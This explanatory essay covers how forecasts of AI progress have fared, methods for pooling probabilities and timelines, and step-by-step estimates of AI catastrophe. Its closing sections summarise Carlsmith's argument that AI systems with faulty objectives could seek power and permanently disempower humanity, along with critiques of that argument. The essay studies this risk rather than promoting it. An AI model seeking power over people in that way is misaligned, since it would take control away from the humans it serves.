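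FrontierMath consists of problems that might take a mathematics PhD student several days, and LiveCodeBench Pro consists of difficult programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* acknowledges that AI matched the experts' 2030 forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro almost as soon as they had made it. The jump was smaller than it looks, because the 33% score came from solving five of 15 problems, and a reader pointed out that earlier models had together already solved three. The time-horizon result came out while the panel was still answering the question.

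Epoch AI's 421 forecasters did better. In a survey by the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, they predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were also nearly right about METR's test of machine-learning research, but their forecasts were somewhat too high on a software test and too low on tests of computer use and cybersecurity. They did worse outside the benchmarks. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be earning a combined $16 billion a year, but the figure was $30.4 billion, and they overestimated how many Americans would call technology the country's most important problem.

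These people were forecasting only a year ahead, and the survey's organisers had mostly recruited them through social media and a newsletter. Half of them expected AI that could do every task by 2030. Those who expected it later were just as accurate about 2025, so the group's success doesn't support the 2030 date. Forecasters can predict the same test scores for next year while disagreeing about how well the tests measure general ability.

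The biggest miss was in mathematics. In AI Impacts' survey of December 2024, the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem in about 2054. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares this forecast with what seems to be a solution that AI produced in September 2026 to one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers prizes. Formal validation could take several years. By October AI had also solved hundreds of other open problems. If the September solution holds, the median forecast was about 28 years too late.

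LEAP's experts came closer in 2025, when their median forecast was a 60% chance that AI would solve one of these problems, or give substantial help, by 2040. A quarter of them put the chance above 81%, and another quarter put it below 30%. A 60% chance spread evenly over 15 years is about 6% a year, so even this fairly bold forecast implied that a solution in 2026 was unlikely. In the summer of 2026, top forecasters still gave only a 5% chance for that year. Todd, who had argued in 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030, gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

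Todd compared several groups' forecasts with about 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. He suggests that when leaders said something would happen in six months, listeners should have expected it in six to 18 months. The scenario *AI 2027* also did well, since events have moved at 70% to 90% of the speed it described. At that rate, an event it predicted for two years after publication would happen 27 to 34 months after publication.

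### Why so many forecasts were too slow

Astral Codex Ten gives two explanations, based partly on conversations with staff at the Forecasting Research Institute. One is that the forecasters made a single large error that affected many of their forecasts. Results in mathematics, programming and reading all depend on the same general progress, so if that progress is faster than expected, the forecasts for all three will be wrong together. Even good forecasters will sometimes be unlucky like this, and future progress may just as easily be slower than they expect.

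How badly the tournament's four AI results reflect on the superforecasters depends on how closely the results were linked. If they were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would multiply to about 3 in 100,000, and anyone who had given such a forecast would look incompetent. If they were linked as closely as possible, the chance of all four would equal the smallest of the four probabilities, 2.3%, and even a careful forecaster could be that unlucky.

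The other explanation is that the superforecasters' usual method doesn't suit AI. They start from a historical base rate and adjust it a little for current circumstances. In most fields this works better than reasoning from a big idea, but in AI, people who reasoned from the idea that more computing power reliably produces better systems may have forecast more accurately.

Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated progress on AI benchmarks, which makes bad luck a less convincing explanation. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes contests that the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021, in which forecasters made this mistake and then repeated it after seeing the first results. The tournament's participants made it in 2022, and LEAP's in 2025. Each group could start from the latest scores, so earlier errors should not have carried over. For bad luck to explain all these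 errors, progress would have had to speed up unexpectedly several times. That is possible, but the later forecasters could have allowed for it.

Experts have not always underestimated the pace of AI progress. After the release of ChatGPT, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* looked back at AI Impacts' 2016 survey and judged that the researchers' forecasts for 32 milestones had been about right overall.

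The time-horizon question may help explain what has gone wrong since. When LEAP's survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours, and 8.4 months were left in the year. If the horizon doubled every seven months, METR's long-run figure, it would reach 1.5 × 2^(8.4/7), or 3.4 hours, by the end of December, which is exactly the experts' median forecast. If it doubled every four months, the faster rate since 2024, it would reach 6.4 hours, close to Todd's forecast of 6.

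The experts may have reached 3.4 hours another way, but the match suggests that they trusted the long record more than the recent one. Todd admits that he did the same to a lesser degree. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so his forecasts were often about halfway between the two trends. He also had trouble with percentages that grow exponentially, where going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%.

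The second explanation therefore fits the recent record better, but "base rates fail for AI" is too strong a claim. A trend is also a kind of base rate, and the forecasters' mistake was to estimate it from too long a period. If shortages of money or electricity slow progress, forecasts based on the longer period will be more accurate than those that extended the fastest recent trend.

Almost all the misses also concern AI capabilities and AI companies' revenue. Most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that they were right. So there is a good case for moving superforecasters' dates earlier for capabilities in the next year or two, but a much weaker case for doing so for transformative AI, which depends on economic effects that have hardly begun.

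A standard correction would also go out of date. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, superforecasters raised their estimates of AI's impact by 2040 about twice as much as experts did, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Superforecasters now expect AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with an 80% success rate by 2028, two years earlier than experts expect. Anyone who still shortens superforecasters' timelines to allow for their mistakes in 2022 may be adjusting for an error the superforecasters have already corrected.

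### People inside AI companies

Company leaders predict human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, decades before LEAP's median expert. Todd's comparison suggests they have been the most accurate group, but it covers a period of unusually fast progress, when anyone who was always optimistic would have done well. Most leaders' statements also come without probabilities, so nobody can score them properly.

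Leaders of AI companies have an advantage in short-term forecasting because they know what their companies have built but not released. A leader who says that AI will do a certain job within six months may have already seen it do most of that job. This knowledge probably covers only the next model or two, so a leader's forecast for 2029 deserves less credit.

The leaders of AI companies are also an unrepresentative group. Someone who thought AGI was 50 years away would be less likely to found a company to build it, or to stay at one for a decade. Once people have joined, forecasting rapid progress helps them raise money, recruit staff and increase the value of their shares. LEAP found only small differences between its industry members and its other experts, which suggests that working with the technology is not enough to explain the leaders' dates. However, most of its industry members work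 outside the leading companies, so they may know less than the leaders do.

A forecaster can allow for incentives by asking how often a leader would say the same thing if it were not true. Suppose a leader would predict AGI within three years 90% of the time if the internal evidence were strong, and 60% of the time if it were weak, because investors like to hear it. The prediction multiplies the odds that the evidence is strong by only 1.5, so someone who thought there was a 20% chance of strong evidence should raise that to 27%. An admission that goes against the speaker's interests, such as saying that an important product is delayed, deserves more weight. So do measurements that outsiders can examine, like those METR made at Anthropic, even when much of the evidence is missing.

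### AI systems as forecasters

An AI forecaster is usually an ordinary language model inside a program that has it split a question into parts, search for news and data, and make several forecasts. The program often uses different models for these forecasts, then combines them. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* tried the company FutureSearch's system on the question of whether Americans would catch half as many respiratory infections by 2040. The system consulted 212 sources and gave a 7% chance, which took five minutes and cost $8. A rival system from Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave between 5% and 10%.

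The speed of AI systems changes which questions a forecaster can practically ask, since a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with Preseen, describes Preseen's system reading election results in Amharic and following Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels. People often don't have time for this sort of work and have to use judgement instead.

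Early claims that AI had caught up with the best human forecasters relied on questions whose answers were already known. A model may have seen those answers in its training data or found them while searching, and telling it to ignore them doesn't work well. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), which reviewed the evidence up to May, therefore discounted those claims and concluded that top human forecasters were still ahead.

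Live contests have since narrowed the gap. Metaculus compares ten of its professional forecasters with the ten best bots on questions nobody can yet answer, using a score where zero means a tie and a negative number means that the bots lost:

| Season | Bots' score per question |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
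| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, calls the last difference far too small to show that the professionals were really better, although four of the ten beat every individual bot. In September 2026, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, an open contest, for the first time, and others came second and fifth.

The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench gives a similar result. Half its questions come from data series such as share prices, and half from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. One, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecaster median on the market questions, which more often call for judgement about one-off events.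 But the institute last collected superforecasters' answers in 2024, so it had to estimate how they would have done on later questions.

Another weakness of the market questions is that forecasters could see the current market price. According to *The copier line*, 442 of the 527 entrants scored worse than they would have by copying that price, and none demonstrably beat it. An AI system that does well when it can see a good human estimate may do worse on questions that no market has priced, and many questions about transformative AI have no market price.

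Questions about transformative AI tend to be conditional. For example, a government might want to know how the chance of a catastrophe would change if countries agreed to pause AI development. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions in about 2025, they did much worse than on ordinary ones. Experts who spoke to Astral Codex Ten in 2026 thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters but expected it to improve gradually.

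Even a perfect answer to a conditional question might mislead the government. Countries may agree to a pause only after a serious accident, in which case catastrophe could be more likely in worlds with a pause even though the pause itself reduces the danger. To find the effect of the pause, a forecaster has to compare worlds that are alike in every other important way. An AI system can work through hundreds of combinations of circumstances, which people can't, but no one has shown that the results are accurate. The institute is testing their accuracy with a strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens.

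AI forecasters have no long-range record, and their short-range forecasts about AI have underestimated progress, as human forecasts have. Agreement between several of them adds little evidence, since many run on the same few models and use the same news. They are also hard to correct by instruction. The institute's experts told Astral Codex Ten that when someone asks an AI forecaster to assume that AI will advance quickly, it raises its estimates on every AI question without working out what fast progress would mean for each.

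## Combining forecasts into one distribution

A planner who has consulted experts, superforecasters, AI systems and a few timeline models has conflicting probabilities. Merging them is usually safer than picking the most convincing one. Suppose three people put the chance that AI will pass a stated test by 2035 at 5%, 20% and 60%. If AI fails the test, their Brier scores (lower is better) will average 0.134, while the mean of their forecasts, 28%, will score 0.080. If AI passes, their scores will average 0.568 and the mean forecast will score 0.514. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) explains that the mean forecast never scores worse than the average of the individual scores. At least one of the three people will still beat the mean forecast, but nobody knows in advance who.

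### The rules

Pooling means merging several probabilities into one by a stated rule. For *n* forecasts *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, with odds *o*₁ to *o*ₙ, the common rules give these results for 5%, 20% and 60%:

| Rule | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean of probabilities | (*p*₁ + … + *p*ₙ)/*n* | 28% |
| Median | The middle forecast | 20% |
| Geometric mean of odds | Pooled odds = (*o*₁ × … × *o*ₙ)^(1/*n*) | 21% |
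| The same, extremised | Pooled odds raised to a power *a*, here 1.5 | 12% |

The odds of the three forecasts are 0.053, 0.25 and 1.5. Their product is 0.0197, and its cube root is 0.270, which corresponds to a probability of 0.270/1.270, or 21%. This rule is also called logarithmic pooling because it averages the logarithms of the odds. Extremising moves the pooled forecast further from 50%. Raising 0.270 to the power 1.5 gives odds of 0.140, or a probability of 12%.

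Someone who trusts some forecasters more than others can give them weights that add up to 1. The weighted mean is *w*₁*p*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ, and the weighted odds pool raises each forecaster's odds to the power of their weight, then multiplies the results. If the person who said 5% gets half the weight and the others a quarter each, the mean falls to 22.5% and the odds pool to 15%.

The rules react differently to an outlier. If the highest forecast rose from 60% to 95%, the mean would rise to 40% and the odds pool to 39%, but the median would stay at 20%. The median is therefore the safest choice when a forecaster may have misread the question, but a poor one when the forecaster who gave the outlier knows something the others don't. The odds pool is also very sensitive to forecasts near 0% or 100%, which matters most when estimating very small risks.

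### Which rule fits which case

No rule for combining forecasts is right in every case, because the same numbers can mean different things. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) derives the conditions under which each common rule gives the correct probability.

The mean is correct when the forecasts describe rival possibilities and only one of them applies. For example, a claim about "Cambridge" might have a 30% chance of being true if the speaker means the English city and an 80% chance if the speaker means the one in Massachusetts. If the two readings are equally likely, the chance is 55%. Rival theories of AI progress are like this, which is why Cotra averaged probabilities across her biological anchors. *Average probabilities, not log odds* applies the same rule to experts when someone is prepared to trust one of them but doesn't know which.

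Multiplying the odds is correct when everyone started from the same prior probability and then saw separate, independent evidence. Each forecast already contains the prior, so the product counts it *n* times, and the formula has to remove the extra copies. If the prior is π,

combined odds = *o*₁ × … × *o*ₙ × ((1 − π)/π)^(*n* − 1)

The forecasts of 5%, 20% and 60% combine to 2% if the prior is 50%, and to 62% if it is 10%. The result is higher with the 10% prior because only the person at 5% has then found evidence against the event, and the person at 60% has found strong evidence for it. We can't tell from the three forecasts alone which prior is right.

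The geometric mean of odds suits forecasts based on the same evidence. It is also exact when two forecasters have independent evidence and both exaggerate by squaring their odds, provided that the prior is 50%. In most real groups, people share some evidence and have some of their own, so neither taking the geometric mean nor multiplying the odds together is exactly right.

Tammet and colleagues also found that a yes-or-no test can hide the difference between combination rules. For forecasts of 30% and 80%, the mean is 55%, the odds pool is 57% and multiplication gives 63%. All three round to "yes", so someone who checks only whether events happened more often than not cannot tell which rule is better. The choice still matters to a planner who acts only above 60%, because only multiplication exceeds that threshold.

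### External Bayesianity

Supporters of the odds pool often cite a property called external Bayesianity. A pooling rule has this property if updating each forecast on new evidence before pooling gives the same result as updating the pooled forecast, as long as the forecasters agree how strong the evidence is.

Suppose two people give an event probabilities of 10% and 50%, then see a result that both consider three times as likely if the event will happen as if it won't. If they pool their forecasts using the geometric mean of their odds, they get the same answer whether they pool before or after updating. Their initial odds of 1/9 and 1 have a geometric mean of 1/3, which the result triples to 1, or 50%. If they update first, their odds become 1/3 and 3, whose geometric mean is also 1. With the arithmetic mean of their probabilities, the answer depends on the order. Pooling first gives 30%,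 which the result raises to 56%, while updating first gives 25% and 75%, which average 50%.

This is an advantage for a group that updates often, since its forecast won't depend on when the members combined their views. But the mean fails only because its weights stayed equal. If the evidence had a 60% chance of appearing when the event is coming and a 20% chance otherwise, the person at 10% gave the evidence a 24% chance of appearing, and the person at 50% gave it a 40% chance. Reweighting the two people in that ratio, 3 to 5, gives 0.375 × 25% + 0.625 × 75%, which is 56%, the same as before. Whether the weights should change depends on whether the forecasts are rival theories, one of which is right, as discussed in the previous section.

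### When extremising is justified

*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) sets out the usual case for extremising. One reason is that probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%. If the evidence supports 99%, a forecaster can be at most one point too high but many points too low, so the mean forecast ends up too close to 50%. The median is largely unaffected by this problem.

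The other reason also affects the median. People who know they are missing information sensibly keep their forecasts closer to 50%. If every forecaster says 60%, each based on different evidence, someone with all of that evidence could justifiably be much more confident.

Laplace's rule, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the observed trials, shows the effect. Two people who have each seen two successes in two trials both give 3/4 as the chance of another success. Together they have seen four successes in four trials, so their combined forecast should be 5/6. The mean of their forecasts is still 3/4 because averaging counts the imaginary success and failure twice.

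*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) turned this idea into a general account, the partial-information framework. In its opening example, someone draws a coin from a basket that holds one fair coin and one with two heads. Two forecasters each see a flip come up heads, and each correctly gives a 2/3 chance that the coin has two heads. The best combined forecast is still 2/3 if they watched the same flip, but 4/5 if they watched different flips. The individual forecasts are identical in both cases, so the person combining them has to find out what each forecaster saw.

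Their mathematical model imagines all the relevant evidence as a pool of small items, some for the event and some against. The event happens if the items in favour outweigh the rest. Each of *N* forecasters uses a share *δ* of the pool, and any two of them have a fraction *λ* of their evidence in common. The rule converts each probability into a distance from the middle of a bell curve (20% becomes −0.84), averages the distances, and multiplies the average by

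*γ*√(1 − *δ*)/√(1 − *γδ*), where *γ* = *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)*λ*)

If the people who gave 5%, 20% and 60% each used a fifth of the evidence, the combined forecast is 21% when they share nine-tenths of what they used, 12% when they share half, and less than 0.1% when they share nothing. So the 12% from the power of 1.5 makes sense for people who share half their evidence, if the model's other assumptions hold.

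In the model, every forecaster is calibrated, so forecasters disagree only because they use different information. The model's prior is 50%, so "more extreme" means "further from 50%".

Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, argue that forecasters should extremise away from the base rate rather than from 50%. It rains on about 10% of days in Phoenix, Arizona, so a 40% forecast of rain there is bolder than a 30% one, even though it is closer to 50%. In the running example, the pooled forecast of 21% has odds of 0.270, which are 2.43 times the odds of a 10% base rate. Raising that ratio to the power 1.5 gives a forecast of 30%, whereas extremising away from 50% with the same power gives 12%. Whether the forecast rises or falls depends on the base rate. Lichtendahl and colleagues also show that when experts share enough information,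 the best combined forecast can be less extreme than their average.

### Tournament results and AI

Extremising has done well in tournaments. *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) tested it on geopolitical forecasts from more than 1,300 people. The extremised odds pool scored best, and the plain odds pool beat the mean and the median.

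Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar ran a smaller test on 44 superforecasters and 123 events, of which 23 happened. The mean had a Brier score of 0.132, the odds pool 0.128 and their own partial-information rule 0.123. Always forecasting the overall frequency, 19%, would have scored 0.152. Their rule therefore improved on that baseline by about 45% more than the mean did, although a few surprising events could change the result in a sample this small.

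The choice between simple rules, such as the mean and the median, matters less. In a tournament sample with 30 forecasts per question, *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) found that the median generally beat the mean. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on an AI forecasting system, found almost no difference between the two when combining ten runs, but either was far better than a single run.

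The best power also varies between groups. Baron and colleagues found cases where it was below 1, presumably because the forecasts were already much too extreme. Teams of superforecasters usually need little or no extremising because, according to the partial-information framework, they are well informed and share what they know. On Metaculus, the combined forecasts were clearly underconfident before 2020 and much less so in the next few years, so a power chosen for the early questions would probably have been too high for the later ones.

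There are good reasons not to apply the tournament results to AI timelines. People who forecast AI mostly read the same METR charts, company announcements and surveys, and disagree mainly about what this evidence means. Different interpretations can count as different information in the partial-information framework, but only if each leads to calibrated forecasts, which nobody has shown for transformative AI. Forecasters also dispute the base rate, so they can't agree which direction is "more extreme".

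When a whole group makes the same mistake, extremising makes the mistake bigger. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to four AI results that all occurred. Extremising their forecasts by raising the odds to the power 1.5 would have lowered that average to 4.2%. The same adjustment may have helped on the tournament's many questions about unlikely events.

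For a single probability about AI, the plain odds pool or the median is a better default than extremising. Extremising needs evidence that the forecasters hold different information, as when a chip-supply analyst, a biologist and an AI engineer have each studied a separate obstacle and haven't yet shared their findings.

### Pooling timelines

Timelines raise a further choice, because a planner can average either the probabilities for each year or the years for each probability. Averaging probabilities means averaging the heights of the curves that show the chance of arrival by each date:

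*F*(*t*) = (*F*₁(*t*) + … + *F*ₙ(*t*))/*n*

Averaging dates means finding the year by which each forecaster gives transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving, averaging those years, and repeating this for every other probability.

Suppose an early forecaster has a median at the end of 2030 and a late forecaster has one at the end of 2060. Counting from the end of 2026, their median waits are 4 and 34 years. Each gives an 80% chance that the true wait will be between half and twice their median, with the logarithm of the wait following a bell curve. The pooled timelines are very different:

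| Timeline | 10% by | 50% by | 90% by | Chance of arrival in 2035–2043 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early forecaster | 2028 | 2030 | 2034 | 10% |
| Late forecaster | 2043 | 2060 | 2094 | 10% |
| Average of the curves | 2029 | 2038 | 2080 | 10% |
| Average of the dates | 2036 | 2045 | 2064 | 36% |
| Odds pooled for each year | 2034 | 2038 | 2045 | 69% |

Both forecasters think arrival between 2035 and 2043 is unlikely, yet averaging the dates makes it quite likely, and pooling the odds makes it by far the most likely outcome. Averaging the curves preserves the disagreement and gives a 45% chance of arrival by the end of 2034, compared with 5% from averaging the dates. A government that needs five years to prepare would draw opposite conclusions from these two figures.

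Reporting only the median is misleading even for the averaged curve. The median, 2038, falls between the two forecasts, in a period when neither forecaster thinks transformative AI is likely to arrive. It would be better to publish the whole curve, or at least the 10% and 90% dates.

The general evidence on whether to average curves or dates is mixed. Taylor and Meng (2023) review it in *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* and show that both methods give the same average date, but averaging curves gives a wider distribution. Studies of professional economic forecasters favoured averaging dates because the averaged curves were too wide. Studies of expert judgement in many other fields found averaged curves noticeably more accurate because individual experts had made their ranges too narrow. AI timeline forecasts look more like the second group, because events have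 often fallen outside forecasters' ranges.

Averaging dates also fails when a forecaster thinks AI might never reach the threshold. Someone who gives that a 10% chance has no date by which they think AI is 95% likely to have reached it, so there is no date to average at that level. The median avoids this problem, and it gives the same curve whether the planner takes the median of the probabilities or of the dates.

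### Reanalysing the AI Impacts surveys

Adamczewski measured how much such choices matter in practice by reprocessing AI Impacts' 2023 survey. Grace and colleagues had fitted a smooth curve called a gamma distribution to each person's three answers, then averaged the curves. Adamczewski changed one choice after another:

| Choice | Effect on the combined forecast |
|---|---|
| Fit a gamma curve, or a flexible curve that passes through all three points | Minimal |
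| Measure the error of the fit by squared differences or by a logarithmic score | Hardly any |
| Combine people by the mean or the median | Large; the median gives later dates at first, earlier dates further on, and a narrower range |
| Ask about every task or every occupation | 63 years, from 2047 to 2110 |

(The published date for occupations is 2116. Adamczewski's reconstruction differs slightly.)

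The fitting method had surprisingly little effect, given that some individual fits were very poor. A gamma curve has only two parameters, so it usually can't pass through three points. One person gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Errors like this nearly disappeared in the average, probably because most other fits were acceptable.

The geometric mean of odds didn't work because many researchers answered 0% or 100%, which forces it to 0% or 100% or leaves it undefined. Replacing those answers with less extreme ones helps, but the result depends heavily on the replacements. Averaging dates was even worse. Among people who gave a year by which full automation of occupations had a 50% chance, the median wait was 70 years and the mean was 784,000.

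Adamczewski chose the median and combined the questions about tasks and occupations with equal weight. This gave a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He is right that people should see a combined result, because readers otherwise tend to choose one of the two. Of the seven articles he found that cited either date, six gave only the date for tasks.

The median is harder to defend, and Adamczewski has very low confidence that it improves on the mean. His merged forecast rises from 20% to 80% over 55 years, compared with 79 years for the original tasks forecast and 792 for the occupations forecast. Merging two sets of answers that differ by decades should not leave less uncertainty than either set had alone. The median causes this narrowing because it ignores how far away the minority's answers are. For full automation of occupations by 2080 or 2100, most answers were close to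 either 0% or 100%, so a middle value is close to very few of them.

He deals with this by showing the spread of opinion next to the combined curve. The middle half of respondents gave probabilities from 1% to 60% for automation by 2048, and from 25% to 100% for automation by 2103. A planner learns more from those ranges than from the combined median of 2073.

### Weights and double counting

Giving accurate forecasters more weight helps when there are enough past questions to identify them. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) does this for AI forecasters by learning each one's weight from its earlier forecasts. On about 850 resolved Metaculus questions, giving more weight to recent forecasts improved the Brier score by about 0.015, roughly twice the difference between the best and worst of three ways to combine forecasts (the mean, median and odds pool).

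Equal weights are a sensible default for long-range AI questions, because few of these questions have resolved and ten good forecasts about AI in 2026 may all reflect one correct guess about the pace of progress. A planner could reasonably give somewhat more weight to people who foresaw recent progress, especially for the next year or two. But a short run of success is too little evidence to justify cutting everyone else's weight to almost nothing.

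Overlap between sources often matters more than accuracy. In the partial-information model, *γ* measures how much information *N* forecasts reveal, compared with one. If any two forecasters share half their evidence, ten of them reveal 10/(1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 1.8, times as much as one, and a thousand reveal just under twice as much.

The simplest remedy is to group forecasts that rely on the same evidence, then weight the groups before weighting the forecasts within them. Suppose four forecasts rely on METR's time horizons and each give a 60% chance of AGI by 2035, while one based on economic data gives 10%. The plain mean is 50%, but giving each group half the weight lowers it to 35%. Equal weights may also be wrong, for instance if the economic forecast is careless, but the planner has at least weighed the evidence itself rather than counted how many forecasts repeat it. Planners can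 identify the groups by asking which forecasts would change if a particular dataset turned out to be wrong.

Forecasters can also converge simply because they read each other's forecasts. If the three people at 5%, 20% and 60% each move halfway towards the group's mean, their forecasts become 17%, 24% and 44%. The mean is still 28%, but the gaps between the forecasts have halved without anyone learning a new fact about AI. A planner who then extremised because the group seemed to agree would be counting the same opinions twice.

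### Models, their authors and "none of these"

A model's output and its author's all-things-considered view are different forecasts. The output follows from the model's inputs and equations, while the author's view also takes into account what the model leaves out, other evidence, and perhaps the opinions of people the author respects. For example, Lifland's own median for a superhuman coder was later than the date from his *AI 2027* model.

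A planner who enters both dates as separate sources counts the model twice. If the other sources are people's considered views, Lifland's own median belongs in the pool and the model's date doesn't. A mixture of models should use the model's date instead, and Lifland's reasons for a later date can help set its weight. Adding survey medians can also count a model more than once, because many of the respondents will have seen the same models.

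Any mixture of models should also leave some weight for the possibility that none of them is right. Cotra gave this 10% and counted it as no arrival during the period her model covered. That is cautious if the worry is forecasting too early, but transformative AI could also arrive sooner, by a path nobody has modelled. Using a fallback forecast for that weight handles both possibilities better than assuming zero probability of arrival.

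Suppose the models together give a 50% chance of AGI by 2036, and the planner puts a 20% chance on all of them being badly wrong. If the fallback is Davidson's base rate of 2.6%, the overall chance is 0.80 × 50% + 0.20 × 2.6%, or 41%. If the planner raises the fallback to 20% because of recent progress, the overall chance is 44%. The weight given to the fallback can matter more than its value. Raising that weight from 20% to 50% lowers the two results to 26% and 35%.

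METR estimated a speed-up at Anthropic that had been very unlikely under the latest timeline model. This is a good reason to keep a sizeable share of the probability in reserve.

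## Breaking an outcome into steps

A timeline gives the chance that AI will reach a threshold by some date, but not the chance that things will then go badly. Base rates are little help because AI has never taken power from humanity, and few people can confidently say how likely an AI catastrophe is. Forecasters therefore often list the steps that would lead to the catastrophe, estimate the chance of each and multiply the estimates.

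Each estimate after the first must be conditional, which means that it assumes the earlier steps have already happened. For three steps, with the bar meaning "given",

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

The formula is exact, so any error comes from the estimates or from the list of steps.

### Carlsmith's six steps

The best-known example is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), written at Open Philanthropy. It examines the danger that AI systems with faulty objectives will seek power over people, since power helps with almost any objective, and that people will never regain control. Joseph Carlsmith limited the argument to what he called APS systems, which outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy. They also make and carry out plans, and understand what gaining power would do for them.

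| Step, by 2070 | Chance, given the earlier steps | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power, causing more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
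| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, one that drastically reduces the value of humanity's possible futures | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%. He estimated the probability of each step assuming that the earlier ones had happened. He gave step 4 a 65% chance because, if steps 2 and 3 hold, companies will be tempted to release systems that later misbehave. He didn't go higher because he expected smaller failures to serve as warnings first. He gave step 5 a lower chance because the $1 trillion of damage in step 4, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still far short of losing control of the world.

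He treated the result as uncertain. Optimistic and pessimistic values for the steps gave results from about 1% to 40%, and his own central estimate varied between 1% and 10% with his mood. He also worried that such specific predictions about the future usually turn out wrong, and that most of the people he discussed the subject with were already concerned about it.

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%. He gave no reasons there and no new numbers for the steps. The best clue is his remark elsewhere that he was considering a change to step 5, because a world with $1 trillion of damage might be more likely to end in full disempowerment than he had assumed. He probably changed several numbers, since step 5 alone would have to rise from 40% to 78% to bring the product to 10%.

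### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. He listed six stages that Trump would have to survive and gave him at most a 50% chance at each. By late March Trump had survived four of them. Multiplying Silver's figures for the remaining two gave Trump a 25% chance of winning the nomination, while prediction markets put it at 75%.

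*Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, uses this case to explain why multiplying stages often gives too low an answer. People forget to condition each stage on the earlier ones, or condition too little, because imagining a surprise changes their minds less than seeing one. They also avoid probabilities near 100%. The market's 75% implied roughly an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and a 90% chance of surviving the convention after that, which many careful forecasters would have thought overconfident. People also leave out other routes to the same outcome. Silver's sixth stage was a convention fight, for example, but Trump won so many delegates that it never happened.

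Eliezer Yudkowsky's conclusion that nobody should use the method goes too far. As Arbital concedes, Silver may have been right to give Trump a low chance in 2015, since many people were surprised when Trump won. Silver's clearer mistake was to think that, after passing four stages, Trump would still have only an even chance at each remaining stage.

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the same objection to Carlsmith's report in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Someone who tries to sound reasonably uncertain about each of *n* steps will put each near 50%, and so end up with an overall probability near 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever the subject. That is 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three, and Carlsmith's 5% falls between them.

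Carlsmith had anticipated some of this. An appendix to his report shortens the argument to three steps, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which also multiply to about 5%. But he chose those numbers to be consistent with the longer version, so the agreement is weak evidence that the number of steps made no difference. He also restated the argument as a list of ways to avoid catastrophe, which gave a 95% chance of safety. Soares replied that this doesn't answer the objection. Any one item on the list is enough for safety, so a list of this kind inflates the estimated chance of safety, just as a list of required steps lowers the estimated chance of catastrophe.

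He thinks a fairer test is to list what survival requires. His example was at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research community. With probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which he chose as illustrations and not as his own estimates, humanity's chance of survival is 22.5%. Carlsmith found the exercise useful but pointed out that people might survive without meeting all three conditions. A competent community might solve a hard problem, for example, so 22.5% is too low even if each number is right.

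Carlsmith's main reply was that some claims do require many things to happen. If someone predicts that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you, you should multiply the probabilities. The steps need to match how the outcome would come about. He thought that almost any story of AI taking over would include most of his six steps, so other routes were unlikely to account for more than half the risk. His original report had added only a percentage point or two for them.

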